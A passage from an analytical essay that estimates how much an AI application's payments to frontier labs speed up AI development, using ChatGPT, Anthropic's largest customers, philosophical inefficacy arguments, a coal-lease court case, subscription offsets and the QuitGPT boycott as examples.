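Most of the gap comes from Habryka's expectation that a good part of the money would go directly towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people can. He guessed that this made the money 3 to 5 times as effective as the average dollar in AI, which turns Christiano's 1 to 2 weeks into 3 to 10 weeks. The rest comes from a small chance that the release had greatly changed the race between companies, and from his view that the new money would add to total investment instead of replacing other money.

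The multiplier is related to another of Habryka's guesses, that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up AGI ten times less than a dollar of direct research. He called it a random guess with huge uncertainty. If q is the share of all AI investment that goes to direct research, and a dollar of direct research counts as 1, then the average dollar counts as

q + 0.1(1 − q).

A new dollar can't count for more than 1, which limits the multiplier:

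| Share of AI investment in direct research, q | Effect of the average dollar | Highest possible multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.145 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 1.8 |

If q is 10%, a multiplier of 3 requires about half of the money ChatGPT brought in to have gone into direct research, and a multiplier of 5 requires nearly all of it. So Habryka's range is possible only if direct research received a small share of AI investment in general but a large share of the money from ChatGPT.

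The tenfold discount applies to money invested in application companies, so a builder shouldn't apply it again to an estimate that already follows API payments to a lab, but it can serve as a rough check on that estimate. Suppose an application company spends a third of its investors' money on API calls. With a displacement share of 0.6, and 0.7 for the labs' own spending and their investors' response together, each invested dollar adds 0.33 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 9 cents, to frontier research. That is close to a tenth, but the one-third share is made up, and a company that spends a tenth of its investors' money on API calls would add less than 3 cents per dollar.

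### What happened next

Rivals were close behind. According to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that Google had its own chatbot and would probably have launched it "a few months down the line". Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* reports that Anthropic finished training Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back. NDTV reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since explained that a release might have started a race. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Christiano therefore seems right that the public would soon have found out what the models could do, even without ChatGPT. But Pichai has an obvious reason to say that Google was nearly ready, and Anthropic might have waited longer if nobody else had released a chatbot first.

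Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing the $10 billion investment announced in January 2023 before ChatGPT was released. Filings that GeekWire examined show that the companies had been negotiating since the summer of 2022. Altman had told staff that OpenAI needed to reach $100 million in revenue to justify an investment of that size. ChatGPT may have made Microsoft more confident in a deal it was already negotiating.

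The evidence for a race between companies is better. In February 2023 Microsoft launched a search service that used ChatGPT's technology. Google responded by demonstrating its chatbot Bard, which got a fact about a space telescope wrong, and its parent company's shares fell sharply (Fortune (2023) covered the staff meeting that followed). City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* mentions reports that Google's managers had declared a "code red" and that Pichai moved several teams to speed up AI development. Google then started developing its Gemini models and merged its two main AI labs. Moving researchers between projects doesn't change total investment, so an estimate based on a 2% to 5% rise in investment can miss much of a race's effect. Nobody knows whether Google would have made the same changes a few months later without ChatGPT's release.

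Global corporate investment in AI fell by about 20% in 2023, to $189.2 billion, Gizmodo reports. If ChatGPT accounted for $10 billion of that, investment would otherwise have fallen by 24%, a difference too small to detect in figures that vary so much. But funding for generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like) rose from roughly $3 billion to $25.2 billion, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2024 AI Index Report* (2024) and a companion article, and OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that raised large sums. This fits Habryka's view that the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than AI investment usually was. The increase is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because it may include Microsoft's $10 billion deal, which was under negotiation before ChatGPT existed. New Electronics' *Funding for generative AI surges* lists the deal among the year's largest investments,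 and if the index counted it in full, it makes up nearly half of the increase.

Christiano seems closer to right about how soon others would have released something similar, and Habryka about where the money went. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of 1 to 2 weeks by 3, the lowest of Habryka's multipliers, gives a speedup of 3 to 6 weeks, which seems a fair guess. Later events can't confirm it, because they don't show what would have happened without ChatGPT.

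### A poor guide to ordinary applications

OpenAI made ChatGPT itself, so the subscription revenue went directly to a frontier lab. Demand was also far greater than for any ordinary application. By early February 2023, OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up, according to GeekWire. ChatGPT now has 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 50 million paying subscribers, according to *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园.

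The largest effect of ChatGPT's release probably came from surprise, which doesn't scale with the number of users. ChatGPT had 100 million early users, 10,000 times as many as the calorie counter. Dividing ChatGPT's estimated speedup of 1 to 16 weeks by 10,000 gives 1 to 16 minutes, but the calorie counter's payments to labs speed up frontier AI by only about 10 seconds. Investors in 2026 already know that a model can recognise food, so another app that does it won't change their plans.

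People remember ChatGPT because it broke records, and a founder can't know beforehand whether a product will do the same. A one-in-a-million chance of speeding up AI by four weeks gives an expected speedup of 2.4 seconds. A chance of one in 100,000 gives 24 seconds, more than twice the effect of the calorie counter's payments. Even one in a million seems high for most applications, since they run on models whose abilities the public has seen. A founder whose product would show people something new about what AI can do has more reason to worry about speeding it up.

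## A complete estimate for a small and a very large application

Most applications fall between the calorie counter and ChatGPT. Two examples cover much of that range: a research tool that pays frontier labs $10 million a year, and a customer that pays $550 million, about as much as each of Anthropic's two largest customers paid in 2025.

The research tool finds scientific papers and writes reports on them. If each report uses 100,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, it costs $1 at the Claude Fable 5.2 price, so $10 million a year pays for ten million reports. The company is small only compared with the very large application. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) counts nearly 2,000 Anthropic customers that pay at least $1 million a year, and only the 250 or so largest pay as much as this company does.

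Both calculations use the same two steps as before:

x = R(1 − d)(p + a) / S

time gained = e · ln(1 + x) / ln G years.

To see how they work, take d = 0.8, p + a = 1, S = $100 billion, G = 2.5 and e = 1. Labs would have received four fifths of the research tool's $10 million anyway, which leaves $2 million of new money. Each of those dollars adds one dollar to research, so

x = 2,000,000 / 100,000,000,000 = 0.00002.

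Dividing by ln 2.5, or 0.916, gives 0.000022 years, which is about 11 minutes. For the large customer, the new money is $110 million, x is 0.0011 and the gain is about 10.5 hours. The gain increases almost in proportion to the bill, which is 55 times larger.

### From round numbers to ranges

The next table replaces the round numbers with the working values and ranges from the earlier sections. The "low" column holds the values that make the gain smallest.

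| | Illustration | Low | Working value | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displacement share, d | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Pass-through, p | p + a = 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Investor amplification, a | | 0 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Research spending, S | $100 billion | $200 billion | $150 billion | $100 billion |
| Yearly growth, G | 2.5 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Effectiveness, e | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2 |
| **Gain, research tool** | 11 minutes | 5 seconds | 5.4 minutes | 3 hours |
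| **Gain, large customer** | 10.5 hours | 4 minutes | 4.9 hours | 6.8 days |

The working values give about half as much time as the illustration. Lowering d from 0.8 to 0.6 doubles the new money, but the changes to the other inputs more than cancel that.

The high results are about 2,400 times the low ones, but this range overstates the uncertainty because all six inputs have to be off in the same direction to reach either extreme. If each input independently had a one-in-four chance of being at its high value, the chance of all six being high would be 1 in 4,096.

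The values of d are the least reliable because they come from hypothetical customers of a calorie counter. Someone building a real application should replace them first.

### Anthropic's largest customers

The $550 million comes from a draft of Anthropic's prospectus. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) puts 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion and attributes nearly a quarter of it to two customers. According to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, each supplied 12%, which comes to about $550 million. Together they paid about $1.1 billion, which would be 29% of the $3.8 billion that customers paid for metered usage, by the figures in 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026).

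Nobody has confirmed who the customers are. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) notes that Reuters did not name them. In August 2025 VentureBeat named the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot as Anthropic's two largest customers and credited them with about $1.2 billion of a $4 billion revenue milestone. But *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (QbitAI, 2026) traces the $1.2 billion to a report in The Information that gave the two names only as a guess by some investors. The case for Cursor is a little stronger, since PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion* also lists it among the biggest customers. The $1.2 billion is a yearly rate from mid-2025, so its closeness to the full-year total of $1.1 billion doesn't prove that the customers were the same.

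If the guess is right, $550 million understates what each company paid frontier labs, because both products also offer models from OpenAI and Google, as QbitAI points out. R should include those payments.

Anthropic has since become less dependent on any one customer, and none supplied more than 10% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. But its largest customers now pay it far more. The top five supplied a quarter of the $33.2 billion in revenue that Sacra reports for those months. That is $8.3 billion, or an average of $2.2 billion a year each. With the working values, a customer of that size speeds up frontier AI by about 20 hours.

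The 4.9 hours in the table also comes from comparing a 2025 bill with 2026 research spending, but labs spent much less on research in 2025. OpenAI's research expense in 2025 was about 40% of the $47 billion projected for 2026. If the other labs' spending grew as fast, S was about $60 billion in 2025, and a customer paying $550 million that year sped up frontier AI by about 12 hours. To have the same effect in 2026, the customer would have to pay about $1.35 billion.

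For a coding tool, d is probably well above 0.6. Individual developers have been leaving Cursor for Claude Code, according to TechBriefly (2026), while the corporate clients who supply about 60% of its revenue tend to stay. Loyal corporate clients would still buy some other coding tool if Cursor didn't exist. Suppose d is 1.2 for the individuals, whose whole subscription would go to a lab, and 0.7 for the companies. If API spending divides in the same way as revenue, then

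d = 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.9,

and the gain from a $550 million bill falls from 4.9 hours to 1.2. At a d of 1.1, the same customer would delay the frontier by 1.2 hours. Cursor has also moved some work to its own model, Composer 2.5, which Sacra says is built on the open-weight Kimi K2.5, and that pushes d higher still. So a company can be among a lab's largest customers and contribute almost nothing to the speed of AI, at least through its payments.

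### Varying one input at a time

The following results change one input to the end of its range and leave the rest at their working values:

| Input changed | Research tool (5.4 minutes) | Large customer (4.9 hours) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| e, from 0.2 to 2 | 1.8 to 18 minutes | 1.6 to 16 hours |
| a, from 0 to 2 | 3.1 to 18 minutes | 2.8 to 17 hours |
| d, from 0.8 to 0.4 | 2.7 to 8.0 minutes | 2.5 to 7.4 hours |
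| p, from 0.1 to 0.6 | 3.1 to 6.9 minutes | 2.8 to 6.3 hours |
| S, from $200 billion to $100 billion | 4.0 to 8.0 minutes | 3.7 to 7.4 hours |
| G, from 4 to 2.5 | 4.2 to 6.4 minutes | 3.9 to 5.9 hours |

The effectiveness of extra money and the response of investors matter most, but a builder can do little to measure either. They depend on chip supply and stock market sentiment. The displacement share, which matters next most, is the only input here that can turn the speedup into a delay, and the only one a builder can learn about from the company's own customers.

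Varying p and a separately ignores the connection between them. The low value of p is based on the assumption that revenue mostly replaces investors' money. If so, a should also be close to zero. With p at 0.1 and a at 0, the research tool speeds up frontier AI by only 46 seconds.

### Mean and median

Suppose each input independently has a 25% chance of taking its low value, a 50% chance of its working value and a 25% chance of its high value. Across all the combinations, the research tool's gain has a median of about 5½ minutes and a mean of about 12 minutes. The large customer's gain has a median of about 5 hours and a mean of about 11 hours.

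The gap comes mostly from e and a, whose high values are much further from their working values than their low values are. The average e is 0.85, 1.42 times its working value of 0.6. The average p + a is 1.03, 1.46 times its working value of 0.7. The formula multiplies the two, so they raise the mean to about 2.1 times the central result, and uncertainty about S raises it to 2.2. The median stays close to the central result, and only about 29% of the combinations exceed the mean.

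Someone deciding whether to start the company generally needs the mean, because it accounts for a small chance of a three-hour gain. A funder backing a hundred such companies also needs the mean, because the sum of a hundred medians would be less than half the expected total. The actual total could still be far from the expected one, because all hundred companies face the same chip shortage and the same investors.

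The gain is as likely to be above the median as below it. The median is less sensitive than the mean to guesses about extreme cases. If the high value of a is 1 instead of 2, the mean falls from 12 minutes to 9, while the median falls only from 5½ to 5.

Treating the inputs as independent probably makes the mean too high. Investors are most generous during a boom, which is also when chips are scarcest and extra money buys least. If a were always 2 when e was 0.2, and always 0 when e was 2, the mean would fall to about 7 minutes. The real correlation is surely weaker, so a mean of 7 to 12 minutes seems reasonable for the research tool.

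### Adding the people

Staff who would otherwise have worked at a lab count against the gain:

net gain = gain from money − (1 − b) × delay from lost staff.

As before, b is the chance that the new company pushes out a rival founder. Based on the earlier guesses, each engineer labs try to hire delays the frontier by about 12 seconds.

If the company behind the research tool employs 40 such engineers, the delay is about 8 minutes when b is zero. That outweighs the 5.4-minute speedup from its payments, so the company slows AI by nearly 3 minutes overall. If b is 0.5, the delay is 4 minutes and the company speeds AI up by a little over a minute. It is therefore hard to say whether a company like this speeds AI up or slows it down.

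With b at zero, the effect of the people outweighs the effect of the money when a company's API bill is less than about $380,000 a year for each engineer of this kind. The research tool reaches that point with 26 such engineers. It would take more than 200 ordinary app developers but only one former lab researcher, because the earlier guesses put the effect of that person's absence from a lab at about 17 minutes.

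The large customer would need about 1,400 sought-after engineers to cancel a gain of 4.9 hours, but only about 360 if d is 0.9. A few exceptional people could matter too. PYMNTS reports that the company behind Cursor hired two leaders of Claude Code in July 2025. If each was worth ten average lab employees and Anthropic could have replaced 30% of what they did, losing them permanently would have delayed the frontier by nearly an hour. Both returned to Anthropic within weeks, so hardly any of that delay happened.

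### Errors that distort the total

The most common mistake is to use gross figures where the formula needs net ones. A builder who forgets d and enters the whole $10 million gets 13 minutes instead of 5.4.

Labs' revenue figures can lead to a related mistake because labs count cloud sales differently. Anthropic counts all of a cloud sale as revenue, although about 16 cents of each dollar goes to the cloud company, according to 龙. When Microsoft sells $1 of OpenAI's models, OpenAI records only its own share, about 20 cents, according to Futurum Group. A $10 million bill can therefore appear as $10 million of revenue at Anthropic but about $2 million at OpenAI.

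R should be what the builder pays, and p should exclude the cloud company's share. For Claude, that lowers p from 0.40 to 0.32 and the research tool's gain to 4.7 minutes. For OpenAI, suppose Microsoft also pays to run the models and half of OpenAI's share goes to stronger models. Then p is 0.1 and the gain is 3.1 minutes, if investors respond as before. This estimate excludes anything Microsoft spends on frontier models from its own share.

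Counting investors' money twice can distort the estimate as much. OpenAI spent $1.47 on research in 2025 for each dollar it earned, and much of that spending came from investors' money. Someone who set p to 1.47 and then added 0.3 for investors would get an estimate of nearly 14 minutes.

The cloud companies make it easy to count the same money more than once. QbitAI describes how they invest in Anthropic, sell it computing, resell its models and keep a fee. Adding up the investments, the computing purchases and the sales would count some of the same dollars three times. The application's own investors cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If they fund its API bill, their money is already in R.

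One-year and permanent effects are also easy to mix up. The 5.4 minutes is the full effect of a bill that keeps pace with the labs' research spending. With G at 3, the gain develops as follows:

| Time since the payments began | Bill grows with the labs' spending | Bill stays at $10 million | $10 million in the first year only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 3.6 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
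| 2 years | 4.8 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| 3 years | 5.2 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 0.4 minutes |

Five years of growing payments put the frontier 5.4 minutes ahead in total, so it would be wrong to multiply that figure by five and report 27 minutes.

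## The argument that one builder makes no difference

A founder who learns that a $10 million API bill brings frontier AI forward by 5.4 minutes may well feel relieved. The reasoning behind that relief is the *inefficacy argument*:

1. The builder supplies a tiny share of the money behind frontier AI.
2. Rivals would supply most of that share anyway.
3. An effect this small changes no outcome that matters.
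4. So the speed of AI gives the builder no reason to hold back.

Almost every builder's contribution is indeed a tiny share of the total. With the working values, the research tool adds $2.8 million to the $150 billion a year that labs spend on research, or one part in 54,000. But a tiny share of such a large total can still be a large amount, so the argument depends on what small effects are worth and how much of the builder's contribution rivals would replace.

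### What a minute is worth

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit counts it as a common mistake in "moral mathematics" to ignore a tiny chance or a tiny effect when it could affect very many people. It may be reasonable to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but a nuclear engineer can't ignore the same chance of killing a million.

In another of Parfit's cases, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart that will supply a thousand thirsty men. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he may not notice. If effects that small don't count, nobody has a reason to pour, even though the pints together relieve a great deal of suffering.

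Acceleration is similar, because a few minutes' less preparation for powerful AI could affect everyone alive. To see what a minute might be worth, suppose that each year of delay lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by r. Suppose also that each year of delay costs L lives that AI-designed medicines would have saved. With 8.2 billion people alive and 525,600 minutes in a year,

expected lives lost per minute of acceleration = (8.2 billion × r − L) / 525,600.

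If L is 3 million, or about one in twenty of the world's yearly deaths, the results are:

| r, in percentage points | Per minute | Calorie counter (10 seconds) | Research tool (5.4 minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 4 lives saved | 0.7 saved | 22 saved |
| 0.1 | 10 lives lost | 1.6 lost | 53 lost |
| 1 | 150 lives lost | 25 lost | 810 lost |

The values of r and L are invented, and the table counts only people alive now. But a founder who calls five minutes negligible is implicitly making an assumption about r. In this example, five minutes has almost no net effect only if r is close to 0.04 points, where the lives lost and saved cancel out.

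A builder who discounts the harm because rivals would fill the gap has to discount the product's benefits for the same reason. Suppose r is 0.1 points, so the calorie counter causes 1.6 expected deaths, or a loss of about 66 years of life if each person would have lived another 40 years. The app has 10,000 users, but 8,000 of them would otherwise have used another AI product. If those products work about as well, the app makes a difference to the health of only 2,000 people. It would have to give each of them about 12 more days of life to offset that loss.

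### Chickens, T-shirts and data centres

A founder might reply that no lab changes its plans over a sum this small, so the effect is zero. Philosophers have debated this kind of argument for decades. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25. Most purchases have no effect on the order. But a customer who buys one chicken without knowing the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more, so the expected effect is one chicken. The same holds for a threshold of any size, T, since a 1 in T chance of ordering T chickens also has an expected effect of one chicken.

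Kagan allows an exception for a customer who knows that the day's sales will fall between thresholds. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) argues that real markets are usually like this. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 the next month if he sold more than 18,000. A customer who knows this can be practically certain that one more sale won't change how many he prints. If monthly sales average 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, buying one T-shirt raises the expected number Richard prints by about 0.00000006.

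Budolfson thinks meat and electricity work in much the same way. Wholesalers and shops always have some spare meat, which absorbs the effect of a single customer's choice before it reaches a farm. Ranchers raise as many cattle as their budgets allow and pay little attention to a one-cent change in price.

An AI lab differs from Richard's business in three relevant ways. The lab bills for every token, so no shop or wholesaler has to notice a builder's purchase. The lab can also save money it doesn't need this year and spend it later, whereas Richard's surplus never builds up because his unsold T-shirts fall apart within a month. Finally, the labs' revenue has been growing fast enough to pass one threshold after another, while Richard's sales stay flat.

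Growth makes the most difference. Suppose a lab's revenue triples every year, and it will order a new data centre when yearly revenue reaches $100 billion. The research tool adds $4 million a year to labs' revenue. If all of it goes to this lab, revenue reaches the threshold about 19 minutes sooner. If the lab is more cautious and waits for $120 billion, it orders later with or without the tool, but the tool still brings the order forward by 16 minutes.

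If managers check revenue only once a quarter, the 19 minutes will almost certainly have no effect, but there is about a 1 in 6,900 chance that the lab orders a whole quarter earlier. The expected gain is still 19 minutes. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) discusses the distinction between an extremely small chance of making a difference and a chance of making only a very tiny difference. The builder's payment can be described either way, and the expected effect is the same.

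Budolfson's account fits better over the next year or so. Anthropic has about $250 billion in cash and investments, and it has already signed contracts for much of its computing, so another $4 million is very unlikely to change what it buys. His account could also hold for longer if investors supply whatever money the lab's customers don't, because the lab's budget would be fixed, like that of a rancher who has already decided how much to invest. Over several years, Kagan's account seems to fit better if revenue keeps growing and affects what the lab can commit to.

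The pass-through estimates already include this slack, so a founder who starts from the 5.4 minutes and then reduces that figure for buffers counts the buffers twice.

Buffers are also a limited excuse. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) points out that the strongest arguments against bothering to act alone are often equally strong against acting as a group. If a lab's reserves are so large that a hundred founders could quit without affecting its research, then speed gives them no reason to quit together either. If their quitting together would affect it, each founder has some chance of making the difference, unless they know that the number quitting is far from the threshold.

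### Helping without making a difference

Some philosophers think the argument goes wrong earlier, by assuming that an act must make a difference to help. Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, gives the example of a voter in a large election. The vote will almost certainly not decide the winner, but the voter may still see it as real progress towards electing a candidate. Nefsky argues that the voter is right, though she thinks some causal contributions are superfluous and so don't help.

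On this view, a builder's payments might help a lab train its next model even if the lab would have trained the same model on the same day without them. But the payments might add nothing if the lab already has more money than it can use. Parfit describes a similar case, in which someone adds a pint of water to a cart that is already full and only makes a pint overflow.

Nefsky concludes that people in these situations have an imperfect obligation, which means they must refrain often enough but not every time. A builder could perhaps meet such an obligation by sending much of the product's work to open-weight models while paying a lab for the hardest tasks.

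The title of Fanciullo's reply, *What Is the Point of Helping?*, raises the obvious objection. If the same model arrives on the same day, it is hard to see whom the help has harmed. Nye (2024) defends the more familiar approach of judging such acts by their expected consequences, so that a larger expected effect gives a stronger reason. On that approach, the research tool's founder has about 32 times as much reason for concern as the calorie counter's founder. Most builders have an estimated effect that isn't zero, so the dispute matters mainly for those whose displacement share is close to one.

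### Coal from somewhere else

The claim that rivals would fill the gap is the strongest part of the inefficacy argument, and Parfit would accept its logic. He imagines that he can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and that someone else will certainly save the life if he doesn't. He should save the arm, because the other person's life would be saved anyway. In the same way, a builder adds nothing to the speed of AI if rivals would replace its payments in full.

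It is hard to know whether the replacement would be full. An American court considered a similar claim about coal. The Bureau of Land Management, which leases federal land to mining companies, had approved four leases that would extend the lives of two mines in Wyoming. The mines produced 230 million tons a year, about a fifth of the country's coal, and burning that much released roughly 382 million tons of carbon dioxide, equal to 6% of US emissions in 2008. The bureau said that refusing the leases probably wouldn't reduce emissions, because power stations would buy the same amount of coal elsewhere. According to E&E News' *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal*, federal agencies had used this "perfect substitution" argument repeatedly.

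In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management*, the court rejected the bureau's assumption that other mines would replace the coal. Briscoe (2017) found that the bureau had offered no evidence that they could easily replace so much, or do so at a similar price. The judge also called the assumption irrational, because scarcer coal should cost more and lead power companies to burn less of it. A government forecast that the bureau itself relied on supported this reasoning. In its high-cost scenario, coal was 52% more expensive in 2030 and the country used 16% less.

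Those figures allow a rough estimate of what the bureau left out. They imply a demand elasticity, n, of about 0.3. If other mines have a supply elasticity of s, then

share of the coal that nobody replaces = n / (n + s).

The share that isn't replaced is 23% if s is 1 and 9% if s is 3. Even at 9%, about 35 million tons of carbon dioxide a year would stay out of the air, before subtracting the emissions from any gas that power stations burned instead. So the effect could be large even if over 90% were replaced.

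The court told the bureau to redo its analysis, but it didn't cancel the leases or require a particular economic model. It also didn't find that the leases would raise emissions by any particular amount. Similarly, a builder's estimate of replacement needs some evidence, such as what customers used before, but it doesn't need an elaborate simulation.

The bureau had also written that Wyoming coal was winning customers from other mines because it was cheaper, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that losing that coal would leave the price unchanged. Founders are prone to the same inconsistency when they tell investors that nothing else on the market is as good but assume that rivals would serve every customer just as well. Both claims could be partly true, since customers without the better product may settle for a worse one. But the more convincing the pitch to investors, the less safe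 it is to assume that rivals would fully replace the product.

The comparison with coal fails in one respect. Supply and demand make it very unlikely that refusing a coal lease would increase the amount of coal burned, but an application's displacement share can be above one. Full replacement is therefore a reasonable estimate for some coding tools, if the builder has checked where the customers would go.

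### Cancelling or offsetting a chatbot subscription

People have debated the inefficacy argument most often over a much smaller payment, the $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus. If labs would have received 60% of the money anyway (the working value), a year's subscription speeds up frontier AI by about 8 milliseconds.

In 2024, after OpenAI dissolved its team for controlling very capable AI, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum cancelled their OpenAI subscription and urged others to do the same. The writer granted that one subscriber had only a tiny chance of affecting the outcome, but argued that the stakes were large enough to make paying OpenAI one of the worst things readers regularly did. The middle row of the table gives this some support. If r is 0.1 points, speeding up AI by 8 milliseconds amounts to losing about 19 days of one person's life, but in the top row the same subscription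 does some good.

Most replies on the forum were about the benefits of subscribing. One reader said ChatGPT made a whole team more productive, and thought the money had too little effect to justify giving that up. Another objected to measuring the payment in dollars, because investors care whether chatbots can make money at all, and each subscriber is a little more evidence that they can. Several people moved their $20 to Anthropic. Switching takes money from OpenAI but hardly slows frontier AI.

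Others preferred to keep paying and offset the harm by giving to AI safety. In a similar debate on LessWrong, one commenter claimed that less than $1 to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for safety work, would outweigh $20 to OpenAI, but acknowledged giving no justification. On the working values, $20 leads to about $5.60 of extra frontier research, so the claim holds only if a dollar to the fund does at least 5.6 times as much good as a dollar of that research does harm.

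That is possible, because far less money goes to safety than to making AI more capable. But a forum reader doubted that extra donations achieve much, since a large foundation already funds the best safety projects and the field lacks people more than money. Dickens's model gives a median offset of $1.20 for a $20 subscription, which is close to the commenter's figure, but the mean is about $17.

*Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* uses a simpler rule, which is to donate as much as the subscription costs. Its author expected to spend $480 on ChatGPT over two years and gave $240 each to GovAI, which works on AI regulation, and MIRI, which campaigns about the danger of extinction from AI. When asked why the ratio was one to one, the author said there was no principled reason, but that it was an easy figure for people to agree on.

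The company that makes the research tool would owe less than $500,000 a year under the LessWrong commenter's claim and $10 million under the matching rule.

An offset also has to be compared with what the donor would otherwise have done with the money. Someone who would have given the $480 to safety research anyway has offset nothing. And someone with a fixed amount to give could do more good by choosing the best charity in any field, not just AI. The ChatGPT offset proposal accepts that this is a decent objection, but defends public offsets partly as a way to show others that one is serious.

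### What the QuitGPT boycott changed

In 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT tried to turn individual cancellations into a boycott, and early that year it counted more than 1.2 million participants. Its complaints were mainly about politics and the military rather than the speed of AI. An allied campaign, Resist and Unsubscribe, called ChatGPT Trump's biggest tech donor. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a political group supporting Trump. Resist and Unsubscribe also repeated QuitGPT's view that the most effective boycotts have been narrow and easy.

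The clearest measured effect came at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply AI for classified military networks. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from 27 to 28 February. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* compares this with an average "daily churn" of 9%. This figure is presumably the usual day-to-day change in uninstalls, because an app that lost 9% of its users every day would soon have very few left.

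New downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13% that day while downloads of Claude rose by 51%, according to The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows*. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Claude also overtook ChatGPT in Apple's US App Store. Anthropic had just refused similar military terms, so it may have gained customers from the publicity even without an organised boycott.

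The surge was smaller than it sounds, because a day at almost four times the usual rate adds only about as many departures as three ordinary days. OpenAI loses many customers in any case. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, cites a study of card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which found that the biggest providers keep fewer than half of their subscribers for a year. Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, also notes that customers often switch or cancel. Since only 2.9% of Americans pay for AI, most of those who deleted the app were probably using it for free.

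There seems to be no public estimate of how much revenue the boycott cost OpenAI. Suppose 100,000 participants had been paying $20 a month and all of them cancelled. OpenAI would lose $24 million a year. If 80,000 of them then subscribed to Claude at the same price, frontier labs together would lose only $4.8 million. The other 20,000 would pay no lab, so each of their cancellations would delay the frontier by about 19 milliseconds instead of 8, or about 6 minutes in total. Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, found the campaign still active in June. The boycott may have hurt OpenAI's reputation more than its income, but a boycott that moves customers from one frontier lab to another does very little to slow AI.

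### Acting together and sending a signal

A builder who would achieve little by quitting alone may still have a reason to quit with others, but only if there is some prospect of an agreement to do so. Suppose a hundred founders each pay labs $10 million a year, and each has a displacement share of 0.8, so one founder who quits reduces the labs' revenue by $2 million a year. If all hundred quit, fewer rivals would remain to serve their customers, and the group's displacement share might be only 0.5. The labs would then lose $500 million a year. A founder whose support has a 1% chance of deciding whether the agreement succeeds therefore has an expected effect of $5 million a year, two and a half times the effect of quitting alone.

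Parfit at first went further. In 1984 he described two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Neither makes a difference given what the other does, but he concluded that each acts wrongly because together they kill. By that reasoning, the founders of two interchangeable calorie counters could both be at fault for a speedup that neither affects alone. He later rejected this view. The draft *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988) says that the mistake was his own and that "we never need to appeal to these effects". A founder who accepts Parfit's later view can still count the chance of influencing other founders, because that is an effect of the founder's own act.

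Signalling, by contrast, can matter even if nobody else joins in. One LessWrong writer who cancelled a ChatGPT subscription in 2024 didn't expect the lost money to influence OpenAI, but hoped to discourage good researchers from working there. If the earlier guesses about talent are right, persuading one engineer to stay out of frontier labs altogether would slow AI by about 2 minutes, as much as about 16,000 cancelled subscriptions. But the writer also encouraged researchers to join Google DeepMind, and an engineer who chooses one frontier lab over another hardly slows frontier AI.

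## Replaceable revenue and irreplaceable design

A founder who accepts that small effects count may still defend starting a company, on the grounds that rivals could replace its revenue but not its design:

1. Rivals would have earned most of the revenue, so the company hardly speeds up AI.
2. Rivals would have designed the product differently, so a better design is a real gain.
3. Building the product can therefore do more good than harm, even if speeding up AI is harmful.

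The argument counts only what the better design adds, not what a rival's product would do equally well.

But customers choose a product partly for its design. A product much better than its rivals will attract people who would otherwise have used no AI, and their spending is new money for the labs. If the product is close to its rivals, little of the money is new, but the product also adds little value.

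### What a better design adds

Suppose the research tool, with its $10 million API bill, has 100,000 users. Over the life of the product, a rival tool would save each user from two serious mistakes, such as missing a study that contradicts their conclusion. A better design would save each user from three. If rivals pay the labs equally for each user, the displacement share is the fraction of users who would otherwise use a rival. The other inputs keep their working values:

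| | 90% of users would otherwise use a rival | 10% of users would otherwise use a rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same design as rivals | 1.3 minutes faster, 20,000 mistakes avoided | 12 minutes faster, 180,000 mistakes avoided |
| Better design | 1.3 minutes faster, 120,000 mistakes avoided | 12 minutes faster, 280,000 mistakes avoided |

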